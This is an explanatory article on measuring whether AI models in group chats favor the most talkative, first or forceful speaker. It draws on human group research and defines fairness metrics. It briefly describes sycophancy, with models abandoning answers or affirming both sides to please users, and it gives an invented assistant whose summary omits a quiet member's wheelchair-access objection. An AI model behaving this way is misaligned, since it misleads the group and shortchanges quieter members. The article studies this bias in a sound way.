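# Detecting whether conversational agents favor dominant speakers in group interactions

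## What it means for an assistant to favor a dominant speaker

A conversational agent, or assistant, is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current assistants use a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. Assistants usually talk with one person at a time. In a multi-party conversation, which has three or more participants including the assistant, several people share it, such as colleagues in a work chat, a family around a smart speaker, or people on a video call. The assistant may then favor the dominant speaker, the person who speaks most, first or most forcefully, by giving that person more than a fair share of its help.

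In an invented example, Marta, Joel and Ines share a chat with an assistant and need a venue for a Friday workshop. Marta, who holds the budget, opens by proposing the town library. Joel prefers a lakeside hotel and keeps bringing it up. He writes 12 of the group's 20 messages and makes six requests to the assistant, including for prices, a lunch menu and train times. Marta writes five messages and makes two requests. Ines writes three messages, one of them a question to the assistant about parking. In another, she rules out the hotel because its seminar room is up a flight of stairs and one participant uses a wheelchair. The assistant answers all nine requests. It then writes in a summary that the group is leaning toward the hotel, leaves out the stairs, and asks Joel whether it should book.

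The assistant appears to have favored Joel. Whether it did depends on what counts as dominance, what the assistant was giving out, and how much of it each person should have received.

### Who dominates, and what the assistant hands out

Any of the three colleagues could be considered the dominant speaker. Joel spoke most, Marta spoke first, and Ines wrote the bluntest line in the chat.

Speaking the most is the easiest of these to count. A member's speaking share is their fraction of all human turns, words or speaking time, and Joel's is 60% of the messages. Totals can mislead because they don't show when each person spoke. A perfectly balanced conversation may consist of rapid exchanges or of alternating monologues, so *Time is On My Side* (2025), a study of video-chat conversations, measures each speaker's fraction of the time within each span of the conversation. A member with an ordinary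 share of the whole meeting may have spoken for the entire ten minutes before someone asked the assistant for a decision.

Speaking first is not obviously an advantage. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models endorsed the second of two conflicting answers more often when a user proposed it in a follow-up message than when both answers were presented side by side. This makes it plausible that a late challenge beats an early claim, but the user in that experiment was disputing the model's own earlier answer, so the result may not hold when Marta and Joel argue with each other. Forcefulness is a matter of wording. "It has to be the library" is more forceful than "the library might work," though both support the same venue. The effect of forcefulness is easily confused with the effect of speaking order, since a challenge is usually both late and forceful.

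What the assistant distributes comes in four kinds, and a member can get plenty of one and none of another.

An assistant can favor a speaker most plainly through its replies. When OpenAI launched group chats in November 2025 (it began retiring them in July 2026), ChatGPT decided when to answer and when to stay quiet. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), each reply counted toward the usage limit of the person ChatGPT was answering, and that person's subscription plan determined which models could write it. So each reply was tied to a particular member, and a paying member could get an answer from a model unavailable to a non-paying member, regardless of how much either of them talked.

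An assistant's agreement matters more when group members disagree. Siding means endorsing one member's position, or carrying out one member's request, during such a disagreement. Language models tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, a well-documented tendency called sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave up their first answer for the user's 58.2% of the time, and other work in which they affirmed users' actions 49–51% more often than humans did. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) recounts that models even affirm both sides of the same moral conflict, depending on who is asking. In private chats, an assistant could tell Joel that the hotel is a fine choice and Ines that it is unacceptable without anyone noticing. In a shared chat they read the same reply, so the assistant must disappoint one of them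 or hedge. Research on sycophancy gives good reason to expect problems in shared chats, but it doesn't show which member the assistant will agree with.

Some assistants are designed to take a side. In the privacy benchmark *MuPPET* (2026), the instructions assign the assistant to one member of a group chat and direct it to act primarily in support of that person. If everyone in the chat knows whose assistant it is, its support for that person isn't a bias, just as a lawyer's support for a client isn't. The complaint about Joel is reasonable because the workshop assistant belongs to all three people.

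The other two goods are space in a summary and invitations to speak. The summary included Joel's hotel but not Ines's stairs, which matters most to a colleague who reads only the summary. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026) describes systems that track who has spoken and for how long, then nudge quieter members to join in. The workshop assistant's only invitation, the question about booking, went to the man who had already written 12 messages.

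### How a group's messages reach the model

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. Typically, the system role is for the developer's standing instructions, the assistant role is for the model's replies, and a single user role is for the human.

Anthropic's *Create a Message*, which documents an interface developers use to send conversations to Claude models, states that Anthropic trains the models on alternating user and assistant turns and that the interface combines consecutive user turns into one. If Marta, Joel and Ines write one after another, the model gets one user turn, and only names that the developer has written into the text show where Marta's message ends and Joel's begins. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* describes a partial exception, an optional name field that helps the model tell apart participants who share a role. OpenAI's newer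 Responses interface dropped that field, and a developer, Ignatiev, asked in *Clarification on missing name field in Responses API* how to handle several users without it. A reply in the thread suggested putting the sender's name in front of each message, but warned that the model would not fully trust that the user hadn't typed the name. The worry is reasonable, because Joel can type Marta's name in his own message.

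So the model often receives something like a short script labeled "user", in which most of the lines are Joel's. Its training does little to help it read that script as three people with separate claims. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem through both of the usual training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model conversations paired with good replies and adjust it to make those replies likely. Each conversation has one user role and one reply to imitate. Developers then collect comparisons between pairs of replies, use them to train a reward model that gives every reply a single score, and train the assistant to score well. When the comparisons come from single-user chats, the score reflects what an average user would prefer. It does not record that a reply pleased Joel and shut out Ines.

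Yang and colleagues suggest that without a rule for settling conflicts, models may "favor assertive wording, frequent roles, or superficially dominant narratives". This is nearly the same as the hypothesis that models favor forceful and talkative speakers, but they offer it as a conjecture, and their benchmark, Muses-Bench, does not test it.

Their formal statement of the problem shows what the missing rule would have to supply. Each user *i* gets some benefit *U<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) from an action *a*, and each has a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*. The assistant should choose the permitted action with the largest total

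*w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub>(*a*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub>(*a*) + *w*<sub>3</sub>*U*<sub>3</sub>(*a*).

Suppose the hotel is worth 10 points to Joel, 4 to Marta and 0 to Ines, and the library is worth 3, 7 and 8. If everyone has a weight of 1, the library wins 18 to 14. If each person is instead weighted by their speaking share, 0.60 for Joel, 0.25 for Marta and 0.15 for Ines, the hotel wins 7 to 4.75. An assistant would end up with this second set of weights, without anyone choosing them, if it took each message in the joined text as equally good evidence of what "the user" wants.

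Whoever sets the policy supplies the weights in the formula. Practice lags behind this formula. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were designed around one user but came to involve other people. They found no demonstrated mechanism that reliably turns several people's preferences and constraints into a plan that is both feasible and equitable.

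### Rival standards of fairness

Asking the model to be fair doesn't determine the weights either. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) analyzed the reasons a language model gave for its interventions while it directed a conversation among people and robots, and found that they were mostly about fairness. But people mean at least five things by "fairness" in this setting, and each leads to a different judgment of the workshop chat.

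Under a standard of *equal response per person*, each member gets the same amount of response, whatever they say or ask. This suits a group of equals, requires no judgment about who is right, and prevents anyone from getting more by talking more. The assistant failed this standard because it gave Joel six replies, Marta two and Ines one. But Ines asked only one question, and it is unclear what two further replies to her would have contained. Equality also has a drawback if the standard covers opinions as well as replies. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) points to research on "equality bias" in human groups, where people give a partner's opinion too much weight even when they themselves are the more reliable judge, and the group does worse as a result.

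*Response in proportion to requests.* Under this standard, each member's share of the assistant's replies should match their share of the requests. An assistant is a service, so it isn't slighting people if it doesn't reply when they haven't asked for anything. Joel made six of the nine requests and got six of the nine replies. Marta's and Ines's shares also matched, so the assistant passes on replies. The standard doesn't cover the summary or the booking. It also takes the pattern of requests as given, though some people may hold back from asking because someone else fills the chat.

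*Weight by quality of argument.* If the group wants a good decision, a good reason should count the same whoever gives it and however often they repeat it. By this standard, Ines's single message about the stairs outweighs all of Joel's enthusiasm, and the assistant failed badly in its summary and its question about booking, though not in its replies. But somebody has to judge quality, and if the same model does it, any bias it has toward long or confident arguments can distort its judgment of their merit.

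An assistant could weight speakers by authority. Organizations give some people the right to decide because those people answer for the result. Marta holds the budget, so the assistant asked the wrong person about booking. If Joel held the budget, asking him would have been correct, however much he talked. Developers already rank people by broader roles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives most trust to Anthropic, then to operators (the businesses that build on Claude), then to users, though the order is not a strict hierarchy. Marta, Joel and Ines would all be users, though an operator can grant a user more trust. Muses-Bench weights people by authority in one scenario and equally in another, and Yang and colleagues caution that encoding seniority alone risks reinforcing power imbalances.

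*Extra help for the quiet.* Members who say little may know something the others don't, and an assistant can easily draw them out. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) tested this with facilitators, meaning assistants or people whose task is to help a group discuss or decide. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with a language-model facilitator, compared with 47% with a human one and 39% with none. The difference across conditions only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.044), so the evidence is encouraging but not firm. On this view, even three replies each would have been too little for Ines, and the assistant should have asked her about the stairs. This view is the most demanding of the five, and it can lead an assistant to prompt people needlessly, since some are quiet because they agree or would rather listen.

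An evaluator therefore needs to state a standard before using data to show favoritism. From here on, "amplification" means giving a dominant speaker more weight than the stated standard allows. Six replies to Joel count as amplification under equal response but not under proportional response.

### The case for listening to the talkative

A serious objection to treating all this as bias is that people who talk a lot may know more or need more done. Perhaps Joel wrote 12 messages because he had visited both venues and was reporting what he saw. An assistant that favored him would then be responding to what he reported, and would lose that information if it corrected for how much he wrote.

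There is a little evidence, from groups of AI agents, on whether those more willing to speak are more likely to be right. In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, agents working on the Wason task, a logic puzzle, bid for turns to speak on a scale from 1 to 5. Agents that held a high-quality answer against the majority bid 2.23 on average, and the others bid 1.85. The paper describes this signal as modest, and across all agents the bids were only weakly related to having a better answer than the majority. People may behave differently, but the result fits the common-sense view that speaking more is some sign of merit but a poor substitute for it.

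The simplest test for favoritism, checking whether the assistant sides with talkative people more often than with quiet ones, is inadequate because the talkative people might be right more often. Favoritism is still detectable, but a test has to separate amplification from a proper response to content. Work on sycophancy shows one way to do this. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two-sided disputes over matters such as property and inheritance. The prompt always contained both sides' accounts in full, the experiment varied which side was the user's, and the analysis averaged over the order in which the accounts appeared. This design separately measures how often the model agrees with a position regardless of who holds it and how often it agrees with the user's side regardless of the position.

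The same method works on the workshop chat. In a second version, the library's supporter sends 12 messages and the hotel's supporter sends five, with the same facts on each side as before and nothing new in the extra messages. An assistant that recommends the hotel both times has a preference between the venues, though possibly a bad one given the stairs, while an assistant that switches to the library was following the message count.

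## How unequal speaking shapes influence in human groups

Groups tend to see whoever talks most as their leader, and the person who speaks first often pulls the others toward their own view. An assistant that favored whoever sent the most messages would be behaving much as people do, so human groups provide a baseline for judging it. Human group behavior may also explain some of the assistant's behavior, because language models learn from text that people wrote, including many discussions in which the most talkative person prevailed.

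### Speaking time and leadership

The babble hypothesis holds that how much a person talks, not how good their contributions are, decides whether a group comes to see them as its leader. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the babble hypothesis*, call the correlation between talk and leadership large and well established. It is harder to show that talking more causes someone to be seen as a leader, because a talkative member may also be cleverer or more outgoing, or may have a role that requires talking, and the group could be responding to any of these. Researchers claimed a causal effect in some earlier experiments, but they restricted how participants could communicate or what reliable information they could get, so the groups weren't much like real ones.

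The World Economic Forum's *People who speak more are more likely to be considered leaders* (2021) describes a study in which MacLaren and colleagues let university students talk freely in 33 groups of four to ten. The groups had ten minutes to plan and an hour to play a military or business simulation game. Each student named one to five people as leaders after planning and again after the game. Students who had talked longer got more nominations, even after the researchers accounted for intelligence, personality, gender and knowledge of the game. Men also received about one vote more than women on average, and the lead author, Neil MacLaren, said this bias did not seem strongly related to any observable sign of how well people participated.

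The study gives good evidence that speaking time predicts leadership beyond a person's measured traits, but much less evidence that content is irrelevant, as the word "babble" suggests. Nobody told the students how much to talk, so the causal claim depends on a statistical correction for endogeneity, the possibility that something else drives both talk and leadership, or that people talk more because others already treat them as leaders. Controlling for a speaker's intelligence also doesn't control for the quality of what they said. MacLaren said in PsyPost's *people who speak more are more likely to be viewed as leaders* that duration might matter only because it goes with other behaviors, or that his team might not have found the best way to quantify content.

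In *Signaling with babble?*, Loignon, Bergeron and colleagues repeated the test with 38 teams and a different task. The 198 students met over Zoom to climb a simulated Mount Everest, according to *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025), an article from Louisiana State University, where one of the researchers works. Each student held information that the others needed, such as a weather forecast or a climber's state of health, so everyone had a reason to speak. The researchers measured speaking time from the recordings and asked the students who had led and how much each teammate had spoken. Members who spoke more were again more likely to emerge as leaders. Teammates could readily tell who was speaking a lot, and they tended to see the members they considered talkative as leaders.

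The same teams also provided clear evidence of the opposite effect, that being named leader can make people talk more. The researchers assigned roles at random, and two of them report in the Center for Creative Leadership's *Chatterboxes in Charge* (2025) that students with the title of leader spoke two and a half times as much as ordinary team members and four times as much as observers. These leaders decided when the team moved to the next stage, but they had no special information and could not reward or punish anyone. The title could also make teammates rate them as leaders however much they talk, so assigning roles at random doesn't isolate the effect of speaking time.

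This makes it harder to define fairness for an assistant. If bosses talk more because they are bosses, then a large speaking share in workplace records is a reasonable clue to who has authority. An assistant could therefore learn to defer to talkative people, and would then wrongly defer to Joel in a chat like the workshop one, where he does most of the talking but Marta controls the budget.

### Gender and the decision rule

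Unequal speaking also depends on who else is in the group and how the group will decide. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, randomly assigned 470 people to 94 groups of five, with zero to five women in each, and randomly assigned each group to decide by majority or unanimous vote. The groups discussed how to redistribute money that members would earn later in the session, and their decision applied to those earnings. The researchers measured each person's speaking time from separate audio tracks.

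An equal speaking share in a group of five is 20%. The average man and the average woman in the mixed groups had these shares:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each man | Majority rule: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

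A lone woman under majority rule spoke about 60% as much as each man in her group, while under unanimity the gap was small enough to be due to chance. In groups of four women and one man, participation was nearly equal under majority rule, but the man took 29% of the conversation under unanimity. Karpowitz and colleagues attribute this to unanimity making every vote necessary, so that the group has to hear from its minority, whether men or women. Under that rule, women in the minority reached a roughly equal share of the conversation, and men in the minority took well over an equal share. In groups with three women under majority rule, the gap was larger than the theory predicted.

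Participants whose initial preference matched the majority's did not speak significantly more or less than the others, which suggests that the quieter women were not quiet simply because they agreed with what others were saying.

After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. Speaking share strongly predicted these votes. The model's coefficient implies that an extra ten percentage points of speaking share multiplied a person's expected votes by about 1.8. In groups where women were outnumbered, a woman received the most votes 13% of the time when the group decided by majority rule and 25% of the time when its decision had to be unanimous.

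The researchers randomized the decision rule and the mix of men and women, so they can say that these conditions caused the gaps in speech and in influence. They did not randomize speech itself. They estimate that 59% of the conditions' joint effect on the influence gap ran through speaking time, but that figure assumes that nothing else affected both speaking time and influence. Interruptions could easily have affected both. *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, a follow-up by Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant, found that outnumbered women under majority rule faced a negative balance of interruptions when they spoke, and then lost influence in their own eyes and in others'. Some of the influence loss attributed to speaking less may therefore come from being interrupted.

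The studies disagree about whether gender matters beyond its effect on speaking time. MacLaren and colleagues found that men received an extra vote even after accounting for speaking time. Loignon and colleagues found that gender then had little effect, and Karpowitz and colleagues found only a small remaining disadvantage for women in influence votes, which could be due to chance. If most of the disadvantage does come through speaking time, an assistant that gives attention in proportion to speaking time could pass it on without any information about gender. The lone woman in a group under majority rule would get 13% of the assistant's attention.

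All of these studies measured reputation by asking members who had led or been influential, and Karpowitz and colleagues deliberately left out whose preferences won. A group can regard Joel as its leader and still book the library instead of the venue he wanted. The findings therefore bear more on whether an assistant treats Joel as the person in charge than on whether it sides with him on the venue.

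### Even turns and group performance

Other researchers have studied whether groups do better when members share the conversation. The paper usually cited is *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010). In two studies with 699 people, small groups worked on tasks including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and bargaining over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor, named *c* for collective intelligence, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second.

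Among groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was speaking, those with more uneven numbers of turns had lower collective intelligence (*c*), with a correlation of −0.41. As usually interpreted, this correlation means that unevenness accounts for about 17% of the variance in *c*. That would be substantial if it held up, but the original paper gives a reason for doubt. In an analysis that combined turn-taking with the proportion of women and members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, the three had similar predictive power, and only the emotion-reading score was statistically significant.

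Later work has challenged the finding. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors described performance better than one, with no significant link between turn-taking and collective intelligence. Their sample is too small to rule out a link, since a study of 29 groups would miss a true correlation of 0.41 about four times in ten. They also describe work by Bates and Gupta in which members' average IQ explained around 80% of the differences between groups, which would leave little for conversation to explain.

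In contrast, Riedl and colleagues pooled 22 of the original team's own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found a single factor that explained 44% of the variation. Rowe and colleagues point out that this analysis left out other researchers' published tests, most of which had reached different conclusions. The analysis also mainly supports the existence of *c* rather than the claim about turns. The emotion-reading result is also open to question, because the eyes test may not separate individuals well. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) cites research suggesting that many people score near the top of the test.

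These studies did not assign groups a pattern of turn-taking, so they do not show that equalizing speaking time makes a group perform better. Able groups may speak more equally because every member has something useful to add. A developer can justify having an assistant equalize speaking on grounds of fairness, but there is little evidence that it would improve decisions.

### The advantage of going first

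Speaking first can give a person influence even when the group trusts everyone equally. Moussaïd, Noriega Campero and Almaatouq (2018), in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions*, show how with a simulation of three people estimating a number. Each starts with a private estimate. Whenever person *i* announces an estimate *x<sub>i</sub>*, each listener *j* moves part of the way toward it:

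new *x<sub>j</sub>* = *x<sub>j</sub>* + *w<sub>ij</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x<sub>j</sub>*).

The weight *w<sub>ij</sub>* is 0 if the listener ignores the speaker and 1 if the listener adopts the speaker's estimate outright.

Suppose the three colleagues are guessing the cost of the workshop. Joel privately thinks 3,000 euros, Marta 2,000 and Ines 1,000, and every weight is 0.5. Joel speaks first, which moves Marta to 2,500 and Ines to 2,000. Marta then announces 2,500, which moves Joel to 2,750 and Ines to 2,250. Finally, Ines announces 2,250, which moves Joel to 2,500 and Marta to 2,375. The average estimate rises from 2,000 to 2,375. If Ines speaks first and Joel last, it falls to 1,625.

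Joel gained influence because Marta and Ines had already moved their figures toward his before announcing them. An assistant that weighted all three announcements equally would reproduce his advantage without adding any bias of its own. To avoid that, it would need each person's estimate from before they heard the others.

Late speakers also gain influence in the simulation, but over many discussions. Moussaïd and colleagues ran each group through 100 discussions and let members adjust how much weight they gave one another based on how accurate each had seemed. Members judged accuracy by the first estimate each person announced. A person who waited had already absorbed the others' information, so their first announcement was usually better than their private guess, and they gained an undeserved reputation for accuracy. The early speakers' greater influence within a discussion agrees with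 experiments on anchoring, the pull of an initial figure on later judgments. The late speakers' long-run advantage is a prediction that still needs a test with people. The model also includes only numbers and trust, so it cannot show how a group responds to an argument, such as Ines's point about the stairs.

The first person to commit to a decision may be a poor guide for the group. *Individual differences in speed–accuracy trade-off influence social decision-making in dyads* (2025) measured how much evidence people needed before making a perceptual decision alone, and then studied their decisions in pairs. The less cautious member tended to decide first and lead the other, which limited the pair's average accuracy. Members' perceptual ability had no such effect. The result is partly correlational because caution was a trait that people brought with them. Still, the leaders in these pairs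 led because they were quick to decide, so a group would be wrong to treat their speed as a sign of knowledge.

### When people weigh each other too equally

Research on pairs shows that giving everyone's opinion the same weight can also go wrong.

*What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes experiments by Bahrami and colleagues in which two people briefly saw the same images and each privately judged a difference in contrast. If they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer. Pairs did better than their better member when both were similarly sensitive to contrast, but not when their sensitivity was very unequal. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* puts the boundary at the point where the weaker member's sensitivity is 40% of the stronger member's. Below that, the pair did worse than the stronger member would have done alone.

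A simple model explains the boundary. Suppose partners tell each other only how sure they feel, which mixes what they saw with how reliable their eyesight is. If they add these feelings together with equal weight, the pair's sensitivity is

*S*<sub>pair</sub> = (*S*<sub>min</sub> + *S*<sub>max</sub>) / √2,

where *S*<sub>min</sub> and *S*<sub>max</sub> are the sensitivities of the weaker and stronger member. This exceeds *S*<sub>max</sub> only if *S*<sub>min</sub> is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of *S*<sub>max</sub>. With sensitivities of 1 and 0.3, the pair scores 0.92, and the stronger member would do better to ignore the weaker one. If the partners could communicate reliability separately, they could reach √(*S*<sub>min</sub>² + *S*<sub>max</sub>²), which is always better than the stronger member alone.

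People have trouble making that adjustment. Because of the equality bias mentioned earlier (Mahmoodi and colleagues, 2015), weaker members also give a stronger partner's opinion too little weight. *Making better decisions in groups* (2017) suggests that people may treat each other as equals to avoid conflict or to share responsibility for a difficult choice. Confidence is only a limited guide to who is more able. Confident people are often more likely to be right, as *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) explains, but partners' confidence ratings drift toward each other over repeated decisions, which hides the difference in ability.

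Unequal weights help only if they favor the more skilled members. In the simulation by Moussaïd and colleagues, equal weights worked best when all three members were equally skilled. With two good estimators and one bad one, the group did best when the good ones ignored the bad one and the bad one gave each good one a weight of about 0.7. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an experiment in which testosterone made people working in pairs trust themselves more. This should have helped when it affected the stronger members, but it affected the weaker members too, and the pairs' joint benefit fell.

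Members of a group can all have a fair chance to speak and still not have equal influence on the decision. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* analyzed 500 text chats in which groups worked on the Wason logic puzzle after each member had tried it alone. Choices that only one member had made almost always came up early in the discussion. Yet of the 56 groups that began with three different answers and just one member who was right, only 12 finished with everyone choosing the right answer.

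## Metrics for equal responsiveness

Checking an assistant for favoritism requires measuring both how people share the conversation and how the assistant treats each of them. Researchers have measured the first for decades, mostly in teams and classrooms. Evaluators have to adapt many of the measures for the second from other fields, especially research on search rankings.

The same invented group can illustrate both sets of metrics. Anna, Ben, Carla and Dev are planning a street party in a chat with a shared assistant. Anna takes 12 of the 20 human turns, Ben 5, Carla 2 and Dev 1. These turns contain 12 requests to the assistant, which answers all six of Anna's, two of Ben's three and one of Carla's two, but not Dev's only request.

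### How unevenly people talk

The simplest measure of inequality is the variance of turns. If member *i* takes *x<sub>i</sub>* turns, the average is *x̄* and the group has *n* members, then

variance = Σ(*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x̄*)² / *n*.

The average here is 5 turns, so the variance is (49 + 0 + 9 + 16) / 4 = 18.5. But variance grows with the amount of talk, even when each person's share of the conversation stays the same. If all four people took twice as many turns, it would rise to 74.

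Variance in turn counts can distort comparisons between assistants when people write more with one than with another. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide money among charities, with a language model as facilitator. The variance of human turns was 2.51 with Claude 4.5 Haiku and 1.75 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes the Haiku groups look 43% more unequal. But people in the Haiku groups also wrote more, with 12.4 turns per discussion against 10.3. Dividing the square root of each variance by the average number of turns per person gives roughly 0.38 for both, so the apparent difference comes from volume.

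The Gini coefficient corrects for volume. It can be written as

*G* = (sum of the gaps between all pairs of members) / (*n* × total turns).

The six gaps in Anna's group are 11, 10, 7, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 36, so *G* = 36 / (4 × 20) = 0.45. A group with equal turns scores 0. The highest possible score is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two people and 0.75 for four, so raw Gini scores are hard to compare across groups of different sizes. Multiplying by *n*/(*n* − 1) makes the scale run from 0 to 1 and gives Anna's group 0.60. Researchers call this version adjusted Gini or inequality of participation. Its formula is worth checking before copying, because *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (Choi and Nixon, 2026) prints it without a factor of ½, which would halve the score.

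Normalized entropy uses each member's speaking share, *p<sub>i</sub>*:

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>* / ln *n*.

This measure runs in the opposite direction from the Gini coefficient, from 0 when one person does all the talking to 1 when everyone talks equally. Anna's group scores about 0.75, which seems more balanced than a Gini of 0.45, even though both are calculated from the same 20 turns.

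The two measures are also sensitive to different kinds of inequality. *What metrics of participation balance predict outcomes of collaborative learning* (Asano, Maidment and colleagues, 2024) compares a conversation in which two people speak 49.9% of the time each and a third speaks 0.2% with one in which a single person speaks 77% and the others 11.5% each. Entropy is 0.64 in both, but adjusted Gini rises from 0.50 in the first to 0.66 in the second. Adjusted Gini is therefore the better choice for detecting one person taking over, while entropy is relatively more sensitive to one person being shut out. Reporting the lowest individual figure also helps, because a group average can hide one silent member. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* did this with the number of facts each member contributed.

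These totals don't measure the timing of talk, which *Time is On My Side* captured with overlapping 150-second windows. In its 1,594 recorded chats between pairs of strangers, people enjoyed balanced conversations more when the two took turns leading than when they traded quick remarks, rating them 7.79 versus 7.26 on a scale with a maximum of 9. The more talkative person's share of total talk time was almost the same in both kinds, 53% and 54%.

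Zhou, Alghofaili and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatMuse* that each person has less airtime in larger groups. This makes the top speaker's share harder to interpret across group sizes. A 25% share is equal among four people but two and a half times an equal share among ten. *Time is On My Side* suggests entropy-based measures for groups.

### Turns, words and seconds

Counting turns gives "OK" the same weight as a turn that lays out a plan. Suppose Anna's 12 turns are short remarks totaling 72 words, while Ben's five are long messages totaling 120. Anna dominates by number of turns, but Ben dominates by number of words. On a call, Anna could also dominate by speaking time if she spoke slowly, with many pauses.

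Choi and Nixon found a similar reversal in real teams. They compared 37 teams of three people with 37 teams of two people and an AI teammate. Inequality in the number of turns was slightly lower in the teams with an AI (0.20 against 0.28), though the difference could be due to chance. Inequality in the number of words was much higher in those teams (0.64 against 0.39). The AI teammates took turns at about the same rate as the people but wrote far more per turn. These scores count the AI as a member, so an evaluator measuring balance among the humans has to exclude it first.

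The best unit depends on what the measurement is for. Asano and colleagues studied pairs of students who taught math problems to a robot. In their first study, pairs learned less when one student spoke many more words than the other while talking to each other (a correlation of −0.74). Imbalance in turns had no significant relationship with learning. Their second study, which used automatic transcripts, also found that pairs learned less when words were imbalanced (−0.89), but the correlation for seconds of speech was weaker and not significant. The microphones had picked up the partner's and robot's voices, which made speaking time harder to measure. Each study had only 13 pairs, so the exact correlations mean little, but given these results, it is risky to measure only turns just because they are easy to count.

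The robot studies also separated talk between students from talk with the robot. How evenly the students talked to the robot did not predict learning. For favoritism, though, talk with the assistant matters most, and a combined total can hide the fact that someone who chats constantly with the group never asks the assistant anything.

### Balanced groups can have biased assistants

The Gini and entropy formulas use only the human turns, so they don't measure whether the assistant is even-handed. If all four planners took five turns and made three requests each, the Gini would be 0 and the entropy 1, even if the assistant answered all of Anna's requests and nobody else's. In the original chat, the Gini would still be 0.45 if the assistant answered all 12 requests.

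In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) compared 138 groups that had no facilitator, a private one for each member, or a shared one. Inequality in members' word counts was similar in all three conditions, even though the facilitators' reminders to contribute reached about one in four participants in groups with private facilitators and three in five in groups with a shared one. The balance of talk among members can help show whether an assistant changes how a group talks, but whether it serves members equally is a separate question.

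### Who gets an answer

Measures of the assistant's conduct start from two counts for each member: requests made, *q<sub>i</sub>*, and requests answered, *a<sub>i</sub>*. With group totals *Q* and *A*,

answer rate = *a<sub>i</sub>* / *q<sub>i</sub>*,

response share = *a<sub>i</sub>* / *A*,

response ratio = (*a<sub>i</sub>* / *A*) / (*q<sub>i</sub>* / *Q*).

These formulas assume that the assistant replies only to requests, as it does in this example. Each of the last three rows of the table divides each person's response share by the share they would get under a different baseline.

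| | Anna | Ben | Carla | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking share (turns) | 60% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Request share | 50% | 25% | 17% | 8% |
| Answer rate | 100% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Response share | 67% | 22% | 11% | 0% |
| Relative to an equal share | 2.67 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Relative to request share (response ratio) | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Relative to speaking share | 1.11 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0 |

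If everyone should receive the same number of replies, Anna gets more than two and a half times her due. If replies should follow requests, she gets a third more than her due. If they should follow speaking share, the assistant looks nearly fair, and Carla does as well as Anna. Dev gets no replies, which looks bad in every row, but under the last baseline he was due less than half a reply. That baseline is a poor standard of fairness because under it Anna is due more replies just for talking more. An evaluator could still adopt it without noticing by comparing the assistant's attention with "participation."

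The response ratio also equals a member's answer rate divided by the group's overall answer rate. Anna's is 100% / 75% = 1.33. If the assistant answers every request, everyone's ratio is 1, even if some members make more requests than others. The highest possible ratio depends on a member's share of the requests. Anna makes half of them, so her ratio can't exceed 2 even if the assistant answers nobody else, while Dev's could reach 12 because he makes only one of the twelve. Comparing Anna's answer rate with the combined rate of the other three members avoids this ceiling. The assistant answers three of their six requests, so it is twice as likely to answer Anna.

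Unrequested replies need a separate count. If the assistant gives Anna three extra replies she didn't ask for, her response share rises to 75% and her ratio to 1.5, but her answer rate stays at 100%. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) recommends separate denominators for false and missed interventions. Missed replies are divided by the number of requests a member makes, and unrequested replies by the number of turns in which that member makes no request.

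Evaluators can't always tell which turns are requests to the assistant. Each 30-turn conversation in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) has six turns clearly addressed to the assistant and eight whose wording leaves the addressee unclear. By design, four of those eight are addressed to the assistant, so counting only the clear turns gives six and including those four gives ten. An evaluator reading a real chat has no such design to check against and has to judge. If Dev wrote "I wonder whether we need a permit," the evaluator might not count it as a request, and the results would then omit his zero.

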